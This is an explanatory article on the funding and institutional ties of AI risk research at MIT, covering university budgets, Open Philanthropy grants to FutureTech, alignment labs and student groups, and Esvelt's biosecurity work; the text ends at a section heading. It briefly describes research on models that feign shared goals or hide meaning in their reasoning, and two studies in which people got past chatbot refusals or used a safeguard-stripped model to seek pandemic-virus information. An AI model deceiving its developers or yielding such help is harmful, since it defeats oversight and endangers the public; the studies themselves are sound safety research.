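# Funding and institutional connections of AI risk research at MIT

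## Who pays for AI research at MIT, and on what terms?

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a private research university in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its researchers helped to found the field of artificial intelligence, and some of them now study the harms that AI systems cause or might cause. AI risk research is the study of those harms and how to prevent them. It covers face-analysis software that fails on dark skin, chatbots that help someone commit a crime, and systems that escape human control. Federal agencies, companies, foundations and wealthy individuals each fund some of this research, and they do not all worry about the same harms.

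Researchers differ most over existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that used machines to make itself permanent would count, even if everyone survived it. Some researchers think advanced AI poses such a risk and that it should come first, while others think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from discrimination, surveillance and other harms already under way.

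Many donors who prioritize preventing catastrophe come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its members typically ask how many people a problem affects, how much extra money would help, and how little others are spending on it. An AI catastrophe would affect a very large number of people if future generations count, and for years others spent little on preventing one. The movement also funds malaria nets and farm-animal campaigns, and many people who fear AI don't belong to the movement, so the label is only a rough guide to what a donor wants. The movement's biggest grantmaker in AI risk is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

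Several parts of MIT study AI risk:

- The Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) works on how AI models function inside, why they fail and how to make them do what people intend.
- The Schwarzman College of Computing, which opened in 2019, connects computing with other fields and runs a programme on its social and ethical responsibilities.
- The Media Lab, a design and technology laboratory, is where Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.
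- The Sloan School of Management studies AI's effects on work and business. FutureTech, a research group with ties to both Sloan and CSAIL, maintains a public database of AI risks.
- The physics department is home to Max Tegmark, whose group studies the inner workings of neural networks. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that makes grants and campaigns on risks from AI.

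### Where the money comes from

MIT reports research spending of $891.9 million for fiscal 2025, which ended on June 30. That total is too small to include Lincoln Laboratory, the defence research centre MIT runs in Lexington, Massachusetts, so it effectively covers only the campus.

| Who paid | Campus research spending, fiscal 2025 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 571.1 | 64.0% |
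| Industry | 159.4 | 17.9% |
| Foundations and other nonprofits | 109.7 | 12.3% |
| State, local and foreign governments | 27.8 | 3.1% |
| MIT itself | 23.9 | 2.7% |
| Total | 891.9 | 100% |

The Department of Health and Human Services was the largest federal funder of research on campus, at $196.2 million, followed by the Defense Department at $128.7 million and the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation at a little over $93 million each. Federal funding has since fallen. In May 2026, MIT's president, Kornbluth, said sponsored research on campus was down 10% from a year earlier, even after growth from other sponsors, so the federal share is almost certainly now below 64%.

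MIT's *Report of the Treasurer* (2025) records $1,476.1 million of sponsored revenue at Lincoln Laboratory in fiscal 2025, against $917.9 million on campus. Only $23.6 million of Lincoln's revenue, before accounting adjustments, came from outside the federal government, and according to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory*, 90% of its funding comes from the Defense Department. The Defense Department therefore pays for most of MIT's sponsored research if Lincoln is included, but only about one dollar in seven on campus.

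The Treasurer's figures for the campus are higher than those in the spending table, probably because they include sponsored activity other than research, but the proportions are nearly the same. Before adjustments, federal sponsors paid $498.5 million on campus in fiscal 2021 and $634.9 million in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, foundation funding rose from $76.1 million to $91.8 million. Industry funding fell from $191.4 million to $184.7 million, even though AI companies became some of the richest in the world in those years. AI projects may still have displaced other projects within the industry total.

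Outsiders also give MIT money beyond research sponsorship. MIT's *Operating Financials* lists $681.6 million in gifts and pledge payments for the same year: $360.9 million from foundations, $200.0 million from individuals and $120.6 million from corporations. Foundations gave nearly four times as much in gifts as they paid in research sponsorship, so the research table alone understates their weight at MIT. Donors marked $398.4 million of the $681.6 million for research and education programmes, and the rest went to fellowships, professorships, buildings, scholarships and similar purposes.

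MIT's own money is harder to measure. According to MIT's *FAQ* on its finances, 45% of campus revenue in fiscal 2025 was unrestricted, 18% was grant funding for the direct costs of sponsored work, and 37% was income from philanthropy that donors had tied to a purpose, school or department. When MIT released its fiscal 2026 accounts, it claimed in MIT News' *MIT releases financials and endowment figures for 2026* (2026) that, with help from its endowment, it more than matches the campus research that outside sponsors fund. In the spending table, MIT's own contribution is under 3%. These are consistent only if the claim counts professors' salaries, buildings and research without a sponsor, and MIT did not explain how it calculated this. The salaries matter for any argument about influence, because a tenured professor whose pay does not depend on a grant can study an unfashionable risk, though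 perhaps without the students or computing power that the work needs.

None of these records lists AI or AI risk separately. Their totals combine machine learning with medicine, fusion and astronomy. Finding out who pays for AI risk research therefore requires going through individual grants, gifts and contracts, and how much of that is possible depends on the kind of funding.

### What each kind of funder gets

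A gift is money that a university receives without promising research results, although the donor may restrict its purpose. Sponsored research has a contract or grant that sets the scope, budget and terms on results. In a consortium, companies pay membership fees towards a shared programme. A fellowship supports a person, usually a student or a recent PhD, for a fixed time. AI companies can also donate computing time or access to their models, which may be worth more to an AI laboratory than cash.

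The table gives the usual terms at American research universities. Individual agreements differ.

| Kind of funding | Who chooses the topic? | Who owns the results? | Can the funder delay publication? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The researcher, within any purpose the donor sets | The university or the researcher | No | What the university or donor announces, plus foundations' tax returns |
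| Sponsored research | Researcher and sponsor agree on it | Usually the university; the sponsor often gets a licence or an option on one | Briefly, for review or patenting | A lot for federal awards, little for company contracts |
| Consortium membership | Members help to set themes; researchers propose projects | Usually the university; members may get a licence | Sometimes, briefly | Usually the members' names, seldom the fees |
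| Fellowship | The fellow and an adviser, after the funder has picked the fellow | The university or the fellow | Rarely | Usually the fellows' names |
| Donated computing or model access | The researcher, within the provider's terms of use | Usually the university or the researcher | Not normally, but access to an unreleased model may require confidentiality | Often just a line of thanks in a paper |

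MIT's *13.1 Intellectual Property* explains that under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities generally own the patentable inventions that come out of federally funded work, while the government receives certain rights to software and data. Companies and foundations typically require MIT to report inventions and either protect them legally or release them openly.

A funder could do the most damage by restricting publication, since a company might want to bury a finding that its product is dangerous. MIT's *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support* bars the university from accepting clauses in research agreements that would jeopardise its research environment, with rare exceptions under its rules on open research. Other universities specify what a sponsor may ask for. Stanford's *Openness in Research* permits a delay of up to 90 days for patenting or for the sponsor to comment on a manuscript,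 provided there is no reason at the outset to expect the sponsor to try to suppress the work. Harvard lets sponsors check for patentable material and their own confidential information, and comment, but does not let them demand changes unilaterally.

These rules address vetoes over finished work but do little about the choice of what to study, which a gift can restrict as much as a contract can. A donor who gives money "for research on AI catastrophe" has no right to read a draft but has still decided the topic. Consortia share that choice more widely. At MIT's Initiative for New Manufacturing, which the university announced in May 2025, industry members fund seed projects that MIT researchers propose, though the members' funding still limits which subjects make sense to propose.

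No contract covers renewal, so a laboratory that needs next year's grant, or next year's access to a company's models, has a reason to keep the funder happy whatever the agreement's terms on publication. Donated access may be the most delicate case, because someone who tests a company's model for dangerous behaviour relies on that company to provide the model.

Federal money is by far the easiest for outsiders to trace. MIT's *Report on the Audit of Federal Financial Assistance Programs* (2025) devotes nearly 80 pages to federal research support on campus. Private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns. Companies and individuals don't have to disclose theirs, and a private university doesn't have to publish its contracts with them, although it must report large sums from foreign sources to the US government.

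Money that reaches MIT through intermediaries is harder to trace. MIT calls the original source of a sponsored award the "prime sponsor." If the Defense Department pays the University of Connecticut, which passes part of the work to MIT, the Defense Department is the prime sponsor. This identifies the original funder in a chain of research awards, but probably not a billionaire who donates to a nonprofit that later makes a grant to MIT, because the nonprofit would look like the source.

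### Overhead

A research grant pays for both direct costs and overhead. Direct costs, such as student stipends, staff pay, supplies and travel, belong to one project. Overhead, or indirect costs, covers what many projects share, such as buildings, data storage, safety staff, accounting and compliance with federal rules. MIT (2026) calculates that 71 cents of each federal dollar for on-campus research go to direct costs and 29 cents to overhead. That is about 41 cents of overhead for every dollar of direct cost.

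A university negotiates its overhead rate with the federal government and applies it only to part of the direct costs. Equipment usually falls outside, and so does most of any large payment to a partner institution. Suppose a project has direct costs of $100,000, of which $20,000 buys equipment, and suppose the rate is 50%. The university charges 50% of the remaining $80,000, which is $40,000, and the sponsor's bill comes to $140,000. (The numbers are invented, but overhead's share of the bill happens to match MIT's 29 cents.)

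If a donor gives the same $140,000 as a gift, the laboratory may be able to spend nearly all of it, because universities commonly take little or no overhead from gifts. The university then has to find the money for the building and the accountants elsewhere. Many foundations also cap the overhead they will pay on grants. Professors and donors therefore both have a reason to call a payment a gift, and the university has a reason to check whether it is one.

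MIT's administrators have worried for some time about the shift from federal to private funding. In the presentation *Gifts vs. Grants*, a physicist, university lawyers and a research administrator observed that private sources were a growing fraction of MIT's revenue while federal research funding was flat or falling (Canizares, Spitzer and colleagues, 2017). In fiscal 2025 MIT recovered $273.0 million in overhead, about $204 million of it from campus work (calculated by subtracting direct from total revenue in the Treasurer's accounts). When a researcher moves from federal grants to philanthropy, the change in overhead will affect the university, though the researcher may barely notice it.

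### Selection and steering

If researchers funded by a foundation mostly study the risks that the foundation cares about, the cause could be selection or steering. Selection means that the funder chose people who already held the views or studied the topics it favours. Steering means that researchers changed their topics or conclusions because of money they received or hoped for. Either could also affect framing, which is the choice of which harms to treat as most serious and which remedies to propose.

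A simple count cannot tell them apart, as an invented example shows. A foundation that fears loss of human control over AI gives grants to 10 of 20 AI researchers. A few years later, 8 of the 10 with grants study loss of control, and so do 2 of the 10 without.

In one scenario, 10 of the 20 people were already studying loss of control before the foundation existed. The foundation gave grants to 8 of them and to 2 people with other interests whom it liked. Nobody changed topic, so the link between funding and topic comes entirely from the foundation's choice of whom to fund.

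In the other version, only 4 of the 20 researchers were studying loss of control before the grants, 2 in each group. After the grants arrived, 6 of the recipients switched to the foundation's topic, so the difference between the groups is entirely due to steering. In both versions, 8 of the 10 recipients and 2 of the other 10 end up studying loss of control, so the correlation between funder and topic is identical.

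Researchers' work before their grants helps distinguish whether a foundation drew them to a topic or selected them because they already worked on it, so dates matter more than grant totals. But dates can mislead, because a researcher who wants a grant may switch topic a year before applying and then look like someone the foundation merely selected.

Selection can also change a field without changing anyone's mind. If each of the 8 researchers in the first version uses the grant to hire two students, 16 more people will work on loss of control, and some of them will become professors and hire students of their own.

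## Which MIT safety groups do philanthropic foundations pay for, and how much?

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, committed at least $22.4 million to AI work at MIT between 2020 and 2025. About nine-tenths went to Neil Thompson's FutureTech group, which started out studying how progress in computing creates economic growth. A student group and two laboratories that try to make AI models behave safely each got much less.

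Open Philanthropy investigated applicants and recommended grants, which Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, usually paid. Both organisations publish short descriptions of the awards. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed five AI grants to MIT totalling $21,769,360, alongside unrelated ones such as $3.1 million for pneumonia diagnostics. Outside nonprofits that support people at MIT received about $0.6 million more, bringing the AI total to $22.4 million.

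| Award date | Paid to | Purpose | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | MIT | Thompson: trends and impacts of AI and computing | $550,688 | Not stated |
| Between late 2020 and early 2022 | MIT | Aleksander Madry: adversarial robustness | $1,430,000 | 3 years |
| March 2022 | MIT | Thompson: same purpose, with new staff | $13,277,348 | 4 years |
| April 2022 | Not stated | Dylan Hadfield-Menell: truthful and honest AI | Not published | Not stated |
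| July 2023 | MIT | Thompson: same purpose | $2,911,324 | 4 years |
| December 2023 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | MIT AI Alignment: running costs and office | $612,470 | Not stated |
| September 2024 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Hadfield-Menell's group | $30,000 | 3 years |
| October 2024 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | MIT AI Alignment and a Harvard student group | $1,170,000, shared | Not stated |
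| 2025 | MIT | Thompson: same purpose | $3,600,000 | Not stated |

### FutureTech

Thompson had earlier studied Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year or two, and how the economy changes as that stops being true. The first grant paid for more work of this kind. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2020)* lists three projects: studying how better algorithms affect economic growth, gathering data on how well machine learning performs and how much computing it uses, and estimating what deep learning projects cost. Good Ventures originally listed the award as $275,344, and by October 2021 the figure had doubled to $550,688.

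In March 2022, sixteen months after the first award, Open Philanthropy recommended another $13,277,348 so that Thompson could hire staff and expand the laboratory. This was 24 times the first grant's doubled amount.

Thompson used the money to launch FutureTech. According to MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, the group's first event was a workshop on the "Computational Foundations of Prosperity", and its members hoped to advise policymakers and scientific funders on how to keep computing improving. The risks they mentioned were to economic growth, but Open Philanthropy listed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

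The two descriptions are compatible. The arrival date of very powerful AI depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve and how much companies can afford to spend, and a funder that fears such systems wants to know how long it has to prepare. This is probably why Open Philanthropy funded the work, although its published descriptions are too short to give a reason. The total for "AI risk" funding at MIT therefore includes research on computing trends as well as any work on problems such as deception by chatbots.

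The 2022 grant should have run out around March 2026. Before then, Thompson had received two more awards, $2,911,324 over four years (dated July 2023 by Good Ventures) and $3.6 million in 2025. If FutureTech spent its multi-year grants evenly, it had about $3.3 million a year from the 2022 grant and $0.7 million a year from the 2023 one. That total of about $4 million a year is nearly 4% of what foundations and other nonprofits spent on campus research in fiscal 2025, if MIT counts all of it as research spending.

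At that pace, the $3.6 million would replace the 2022 grant for about 13 months. FutureTech would then have to win another award, find another funder, or shrink. Open Philanthropy's list dates from November 2025, so it would not show a renewal made in 2026.

Open Philanthropy described the 2025 award as a gift and the earlier ones as grants. The distinction could affect overhead. At the average share MIT takes from federal research money, overhead would be about $1 million of the $3.6 million, but MIT might take nothing from a gift. People use these words loosely, though. CSAIL called the 2022 award both a "grant" and a "prize" in its announcement, so the funder's label doesn't prove that MIT's accountants treated the 2025 money differently.

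### The two technical laboratories

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Madry's work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Adversarial robustness is an AI model's ability to withstand inputs altered to fool it. For example, an image classifier that recognises a school bus may fail after an attacker changes the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Open Philanthropy gave no date for the grant, but it was probably made between November 2020 and March 2022, because it is listed between awards from those months and the list of MIT grants appears to run from newest to oldest. The list has no follow-up grant for Madry, who later went to work at OpenAI.

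Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at CSAIL, which studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Hadfield-Menell's first known award came from a $14,459,002 round of grants for projects on deep learning and alignment. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Hadfield-Menell among 24 recipients, under "truthful and honest AI", but doesn't give individual amounts. An even split would be about $600,000 each, which is a weak guide to any one award. For comparison, David Bau of Northeastern University, another of the 24, later received a separate grant of $562,128 over two years.

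The only published amount for Hadfield-Menell's group is $30,000 over three years, listed in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group*. That is $10,000 a year, which would not pay one PhD student. Good Ventures says the award follows support in March 2024 but gives no amount for it. It is also unclear from the wording whether the earlier support went to Hadfield-Menell's group or to the Berkeley nonprofit for something else.

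The Algorithmic Alignment Group receives this money but does not study only catastrophic risks. Its 2025 papers include work on sexual and other abuse of video deepfakes, the risks of AI models that anyone can download, and the unreliability of tests for a model's cultural values. At least the deepfake abuse is already happening. But the papers had many authors at other institutions, and Hadfield-Menell has other funders, so they are weak evidence of what a laboratory funded only by Coefficient Giving would study.

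The funder openly tries to move researchers towards its topics. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research and invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" the subject. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with stars on eight favourites and daggers on three that applicants should preferably avoid. The favourites include models that pretend to share their developers' goals and models that hide meaning in their written reasoning. None of the 21 areas is about discrimination, surveillance or jobs. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of importance.

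One of the starred areas is "alternatives to adversarial training". Adversarial training, which Madry did much to develop, means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. A few years after paying for Madry's robustness work, the same funder was seeking a replacement for the field's standard method. A laboratory that depends on such grants has to follow the funder's changing interests or find money elsewhere.

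Under the 2025 call, new professors could also apply for money to start a laboratory. These grants may give a funder the most influence, since a professor's first large grant often determines which students and equipment the laboratory has for years. By November 2025, Open Philanthropy had listed no new technical safety grant to MIT. It may have rejected MIT's applicants or been slow to publish its grants, or nobody at MIT may have applied.

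Governments now run similar competitions. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose 60 alignment projects in one funding round, including one by the MIT economist Stephen Morris and Yale's Dirk Bergemann. They are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of advanced AI. Both are established economists using tools they already had on a problem the funder wanted solved. This counts as steering if the term covers influence over research topics, but it would be odd to object without some sign that the money also affected their conclusions.

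### Students and intermediaries

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) is a group of students who research how to reduce risks from advanced AI. Its money comes through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that supports AI safety work around Harvard and MIT. The first award, listed in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — General Support for MIT AI Alignment*, was $612,470 for running costs and office space. The second, listed in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Student AI Safety Groups*, was $1,170,000 for MAIA and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team together. If the two groups split the second award evenly, MAIA has received almost $1.2 million in total, not far below what Madry's laboratory got for three years of research.

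Open Philanthropy filed both awards under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, so they don't appear when its database is filtered for AI risk grants.

Student groups also complicate the before-and-after test for selection and steering. Students may join MAIA before they choose a research topic, and some will go on to PhDs and already be studying loss of control when they apply for grants. A funder would then appear only to have selected them, even though its money had helped interest them in the subject years earlier. It is hard to say how often this happens at MIT, since many students presumably join because they are already worried about AI risk.

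Hadfield-Menell's $30,000 went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helps university research groups. Open Philanthropy, describing another grant to BERI, of $70,000, said BERI can provide services that would be difficult or impossible for groups to get through normal university channels. A university has to approve an award, charge overhead where it applies and follow its own hiring and purchasing rules, which is a lot of paperwork for $10,000 a year. A nonprofit can pay a contractor or a travel bill directly.

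Coefficient Giving has used the same arrangement elsewhere. Open Philanthropy lists $775,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for its InterACT Lab and $59,400 to BERI for the same lab, so about 7% of the money went through BERI. The university's grant presumably pays for students and staff, and BERI's for things the university is slow to buy. A student group has a more basic reason to use an intermediary, because it usually can't sign a lease or employ anyone.

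The intermediaries make the money harder to find from MIT's side. CBAI can pay for an office that MIT students use without the money entering MIT's accounts, so the foundation totals in those accounts omit this support. I see no sign that the intermediaries exist to hide the donor, because Good Ventures publishes these awards.

### Adding up the grants

FutureTech's four awards come to $20,339,360. Its share of the whole depends on which of the other awards one counts.

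| Awards included | Total ($ million) | FutureTech's share |
|---|---|---|
| The five AI grants paid to MIT | 21.77 | 93% |
| Plus the BERI grant and MAIA's own grant | 22.41 | 91% |
| Plus the whole grant shared with Harvard's students | 23.58 | 86% |
| Plus a guess of $1.2 million for Hadfield-Menell's 2022 award | 24.78 | 82% |

Although the guess in the last row is twice the average for that round, FutureTech still has more than four-fifths of the money. Only a large unpublished award to another MIT group would change this. Such awards may exist, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish every grant, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not give a total for the unpublished ones.

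Most of the money that this funder classifies as AI risk funding at MIT therefore went to FutureTech, whose stated purpose is to model trends in computing and their effects. Much less went to work on making AI systems safe, although FutureTech now also studies AI risk directly.

### Who pays for the AI Risk Repository?

The AI Risk Repository is FutureTech's public database of the dangers that researchers, companies and governments have attributed to AI. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it by searching for existing lists of AI risks and copying out every entry (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team classifies each risk by cause (a person or an AI system, on purpose or by accident, before or after release) and by subject, in seven domains ranging from discrimination to the failure of AI systems to do what people intend.

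Coefficient Giving paid for the repository. In its acknowledgments, the team states that the funder had no role in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting. The team doesn't identify the grant there, and Open Philanthropy's list of MIT awards has no separate entry for the repository. The money may have come from Thompson's grants, from an unpublished Coefficient Giving award, or through the University of Queensland in Australia, where several team members also work.

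The website is less informative than the paper, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page does not name a funder. At least seven of the current and former contributors listed there are affiliated with CBAI, so organisations that Coefficient Giving supports probably provide the repository with people as well as money. However, the published CBAI grants are for student groups and don't show who paid these seven contributors.

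One author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Two others, James Dao and Soroush Pour, work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. The authors declare the two Harmony jobs as a potential conflict of interest, but mention Uuk's employer only in the list of affiliations.

The repository's method limits how far it could lean towards the risks its funder fears most, because the team catalogues other people's lists and tries to keep their wording. For the seven domains, the team started from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 classification of harms from language models, which has categories such as discrimination, misinformation and misuse. They added to it because many published risks did not fit, especially failures of AI safety, security vulnerabilities and reckless competition between developers. The result covers bias, privacy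 and working conditions at least as fully as loss of control.

The choice of documents is more open to bias. Of the 74, Slattery and colleagues found 21 by searching databases and 13 by following citations. The other 40 came from recommendations by experts, authors and the public. People recommend what they and their colleagues read, so a project with many contacts in AI safety may hear more about that field's documents. Applying the same entry criteria to every document reduced this problem, but it could not bring in documents that nobody had mentioned.

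The team accepts that the repository depends on continued institutional support, and promises to label the website a static archive if updates stop. A funder could therefore end the project by withdrawing support, even if it never commented on a draft.

The dates are mixed evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence on FutureTech's research. Thompson studied the economics of computing before Open Philanthropy's first grant, so the funder selected an existing researcher and then greatly enlarged the laboratory. CSAIL's announcement of FutureTech mentions nothing like the repository, whose first version appeared in 2024, after Thompson had received awards worth $16.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with AI risk. We would expect that order if the funder had steered the research. But the repository may also have come about because FutureTech had taken on people with other interests,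 such as the social psychologist Alexander Saeri, or because ChatGPT had made AI risk a popular subject. The original proposal, or a letter showing who first suggested the project, would be better evidence than the dates.

### Other donors

Other donors close to effective altruism may also have paid people at MIT. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve evaluators in three tracks, including one on fairness and one on freedom. The fund's grant list, which Longterm Wiki has copied, shows the project and the charity receiving the money in separate columns, so an MIT researcher's project could appear under the name of a charity with no visible link to the university.

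The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, is even harder to connect with a university because it gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. A graduate student could live on such a grant without MIT handling the money. Wealthy staff and investors of the AI company Anthropic are another possible source. It is not yet clear how much any of these donors has paid to people at MIT.

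Coefficient Giving also directs a growing amount of money from donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 and more than doubled the amount from these other donors, so its next grant to MIT may come from someone other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, is a useful comparison because it stands outside effective altruism. Its AI2050 programme asks researchers to imagine that AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work on whatever made that possible. Moore and Halpern (2026), in *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, name five MIT faculty members among the new fellows:

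- Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist and computer scientist, wants to turn patterns that AI detects into theories that people can test.
- Alex Damian works on the mathematics of deep learning and has a project on training AI models effectively.
- Bailey Flanigan, who works in both political science and computer science, studies methods of democratic decision-making, such as how to choose the members of a citizens' assembly.
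- Yunha Hwang uses machine learning to study the genomes of microbes.
- Manish Raghavan studies what happens when algorithms make decisions about people, including discrimination in hiring.

Raghavan's field is clearly AI risk research, and Flanigan's work could bear on who controls AI. The other three are mainly trying to understand AI or use it for science. Schmidt Sciences is spending $12 million on the whole 2026 cohort, at MIT and elsewhere, which is less than Thompson received in a single 2022 grant. Schmidt Sciences gives modest sums across many subjects, while Coefficient Giving made one large grant at MIT and several small ones.

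The two funders overlap. Hadfield-Menell is also an AI2050 fellow, with a project on AI systems that stay uncertain about what people want and adapt as their power to affect the world grows. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists the project under alignment, one of the programme's "hard problems". Representatives of both funders presented their programmes to faculty at the same Ohio State University event, according to the university's *Event Recap*. The funders also share a financial interest in Anthropic, which named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others when it announced its first big investment round in 2021.

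## Who paid for MIT's warnings about AI and biological weapons?

In 2023, Kevin Esvelt's group at the MIT Media Lab published two papers warning that chatbots could help people start a pandemic. Open Philanthropy paid for at least one of them. It also awarded about $5.5 million for the group's work from 2019 onwards, and about $9.4 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded. Critics complained that the papers lacked a basic comparison with internet search, and that policy organisations also funded by Open Philanthropy were using weak evidence to argue for restrictions on AI models.

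The $22.4 million total for AI at MIT excludes the $5.5 million, because Open Philanthropy filed the first grant under catastrophic risks in general and the rest under biosecurity.

### Grants to Esvelt's group and SecureBio

Esvelt is a genetic engineer who helped propose CRISPR gene drives in 2014. A gene drive spreads a genetic change through a wild population, so one laboratory could in principle alter a whole species. Two nonprofits grew out of Esvelt's later work on preventing pandemics. SecureBio looks for new pathogens in wastewater and tests AI models on virology. SecureDNA, a foundation in Zug, Switzerland, screens orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers don't unknowingly fill dangerous ones. Longterm Wiki describes the two as legally separate.

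| Award date | Paid to | Purpose | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | MIT Media Lab | Esvelt: catastrophic risks, global health, animal welfare | $1,000,000 | 2 years |
| March 2021 | MIT Media Lab | Esvelt: biosecurity | $1,000,000 | 2 years |
| November 2021 | BERI | Four grants for its work with Esvelt's group | $451,571 | 2 years |
| After November 2021 | BERI | Support for Esvelt's group | $100,000 | Not stated |
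| November 2022 | SecureBio | Not stated | About $1.4 million | Not stated |
| December 2022 | MIT Media Lab | Esvelt: mainly early detection of threats | $2,648,881 | 3 years |
| After November 2022 | SecureBio | Pathogen early warning | $570,000 | Not stated |
| After December 2022 | MIT Media Lab | Gift for Esvelt's group | $264,000 | Not stated |
| Not stated | SecureBio | Nucleic Acid Observatory (wastewater monitoring) | $3,430,000 | Not stated |
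| November 2024 | SecureBio | General support | $4,000,000 | 3 years |
| March 2025 | SecureBio | Experts' scores on an AI virology test | $37,000 | Not stated |

Most of these figures come from the funder's own descriptions, such as Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* and Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab*. The $1.4 million is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other SecureBio awards from Longterm Wiki's $9.4 million total. About a tenth of the money for Esvelt's MIT group went through BERI, the nonprofit that also handled the small award to Hadfield-Menell's laboratory.

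Only the smallest award in the table mentions AI. Open Philanthropy described its largest grant to the Media Lab as primarily for early detection, and the group began studying chatbots a few months later, when interest in them was widespread. The funder therefore probably didn't commission the chatbot research, though the grant was flexible and informal suggestions about how to use it would have left no record.

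The dates also suggest that the grants went to Esvelt because of concerns he already had, more than they steered his research. He was publishing on the dangers of gene drives about five years before the first grant. The grants' stated purpose did narrow, from three subjects in 2019 to biosecurity alone in 2021, but Esvelt's interests may have moved in that direction anyway, especially during a pandemic.

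The FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, also supported SecureBio. In 2022 the fund listed a grant of about $1.2 million to hire staff for Esvelt's pandemic work. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and the bankruptcy estate later asked charities to return money. It is unclear how much SecureBio had received by then or whether it gave any back. Open Philanthropy's first known award to SecureBio also dates from November 2022. Open Philanthropy may have been replacing the lost funding, although funders usually take more than a few weeks to arrange a grant.

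It is also unclear who pays for SecureDNA. Grants to SecureBio or to Esvelt's laboratory can't simply be counted as SecureDNA's money, even though Esvelt is connected to all three.

### The class exercise and the hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and pointed the groups towards published methods and possible suppliers. Two groups sometimes met refusals but got around them with tricks they found online, and the third group met no refusals.

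The paper's conclusion was much stronger than its experiment, which involved no laboratory work. Soice and colleagues wrote that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Yet they acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert, that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and that the experiment was a qualitative class exercise without detailed records.

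The group's next paper was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people for a hackathon at MIT. They gave each person the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and a "Spicy" version whose developers had trained it to ignore its safeguards. The participants had to play a terrorist who openly admits to wanting a pandemic virus. The researchers chose a historical virus to which most people now have some immunity.

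The ordinary model nearly always refused to help, while the Spicy model nearly always tried. In one to three hours, no participant collected all the information the researchers judged necessary, though one came very close. The researchers could get all of it from the Spicy model in under an hour, but they already knew which answers were wrong. They estimated that removing the safeguards cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original model.

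Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who release a model's weights, or fail to protect them from theft, be liable for any catastrophe that results and carry insurance against it. A developer whose model could not help cause a catastrophe would pay little or nothing. They did not propose banning open models, but one critic replied that the proposal would in effect do so, and that if the government had required such insurance for open-source software in 1995, developers would have released almost none of it.

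### What the authors disclosed

Gopal and colleagues disclosed funding from Open Philanthropy but didn't identify the grant or describe the funder's role. Soice and colleagues didn't name a funder, so it isn't certain who paid for the class exercise, but Open Philanthropy was supporting Esvelt's laboratory at the time.

Neither paper has a statement of competing interests, but the authors gave their affiliations. Seven of the hackathon paper's nine authors listed a post at SecureBio. Esvelt listed both SecureBio and SecureDNA.

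These affiliations matter because Soice and colleagues called for outside experts to test AI models before release, which SecureBio now does, and for suppliers to screen all synthetic DNA, which SecureDNA now does. Both are nonprofits, so no shareholder stood to gain, and people who think screening is vital would naturally both recommend it and build it. But new rules could bring the nonprofits more work, donations and influence. Soice and colleagues should have added two lines saying so.

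### The missing comparison

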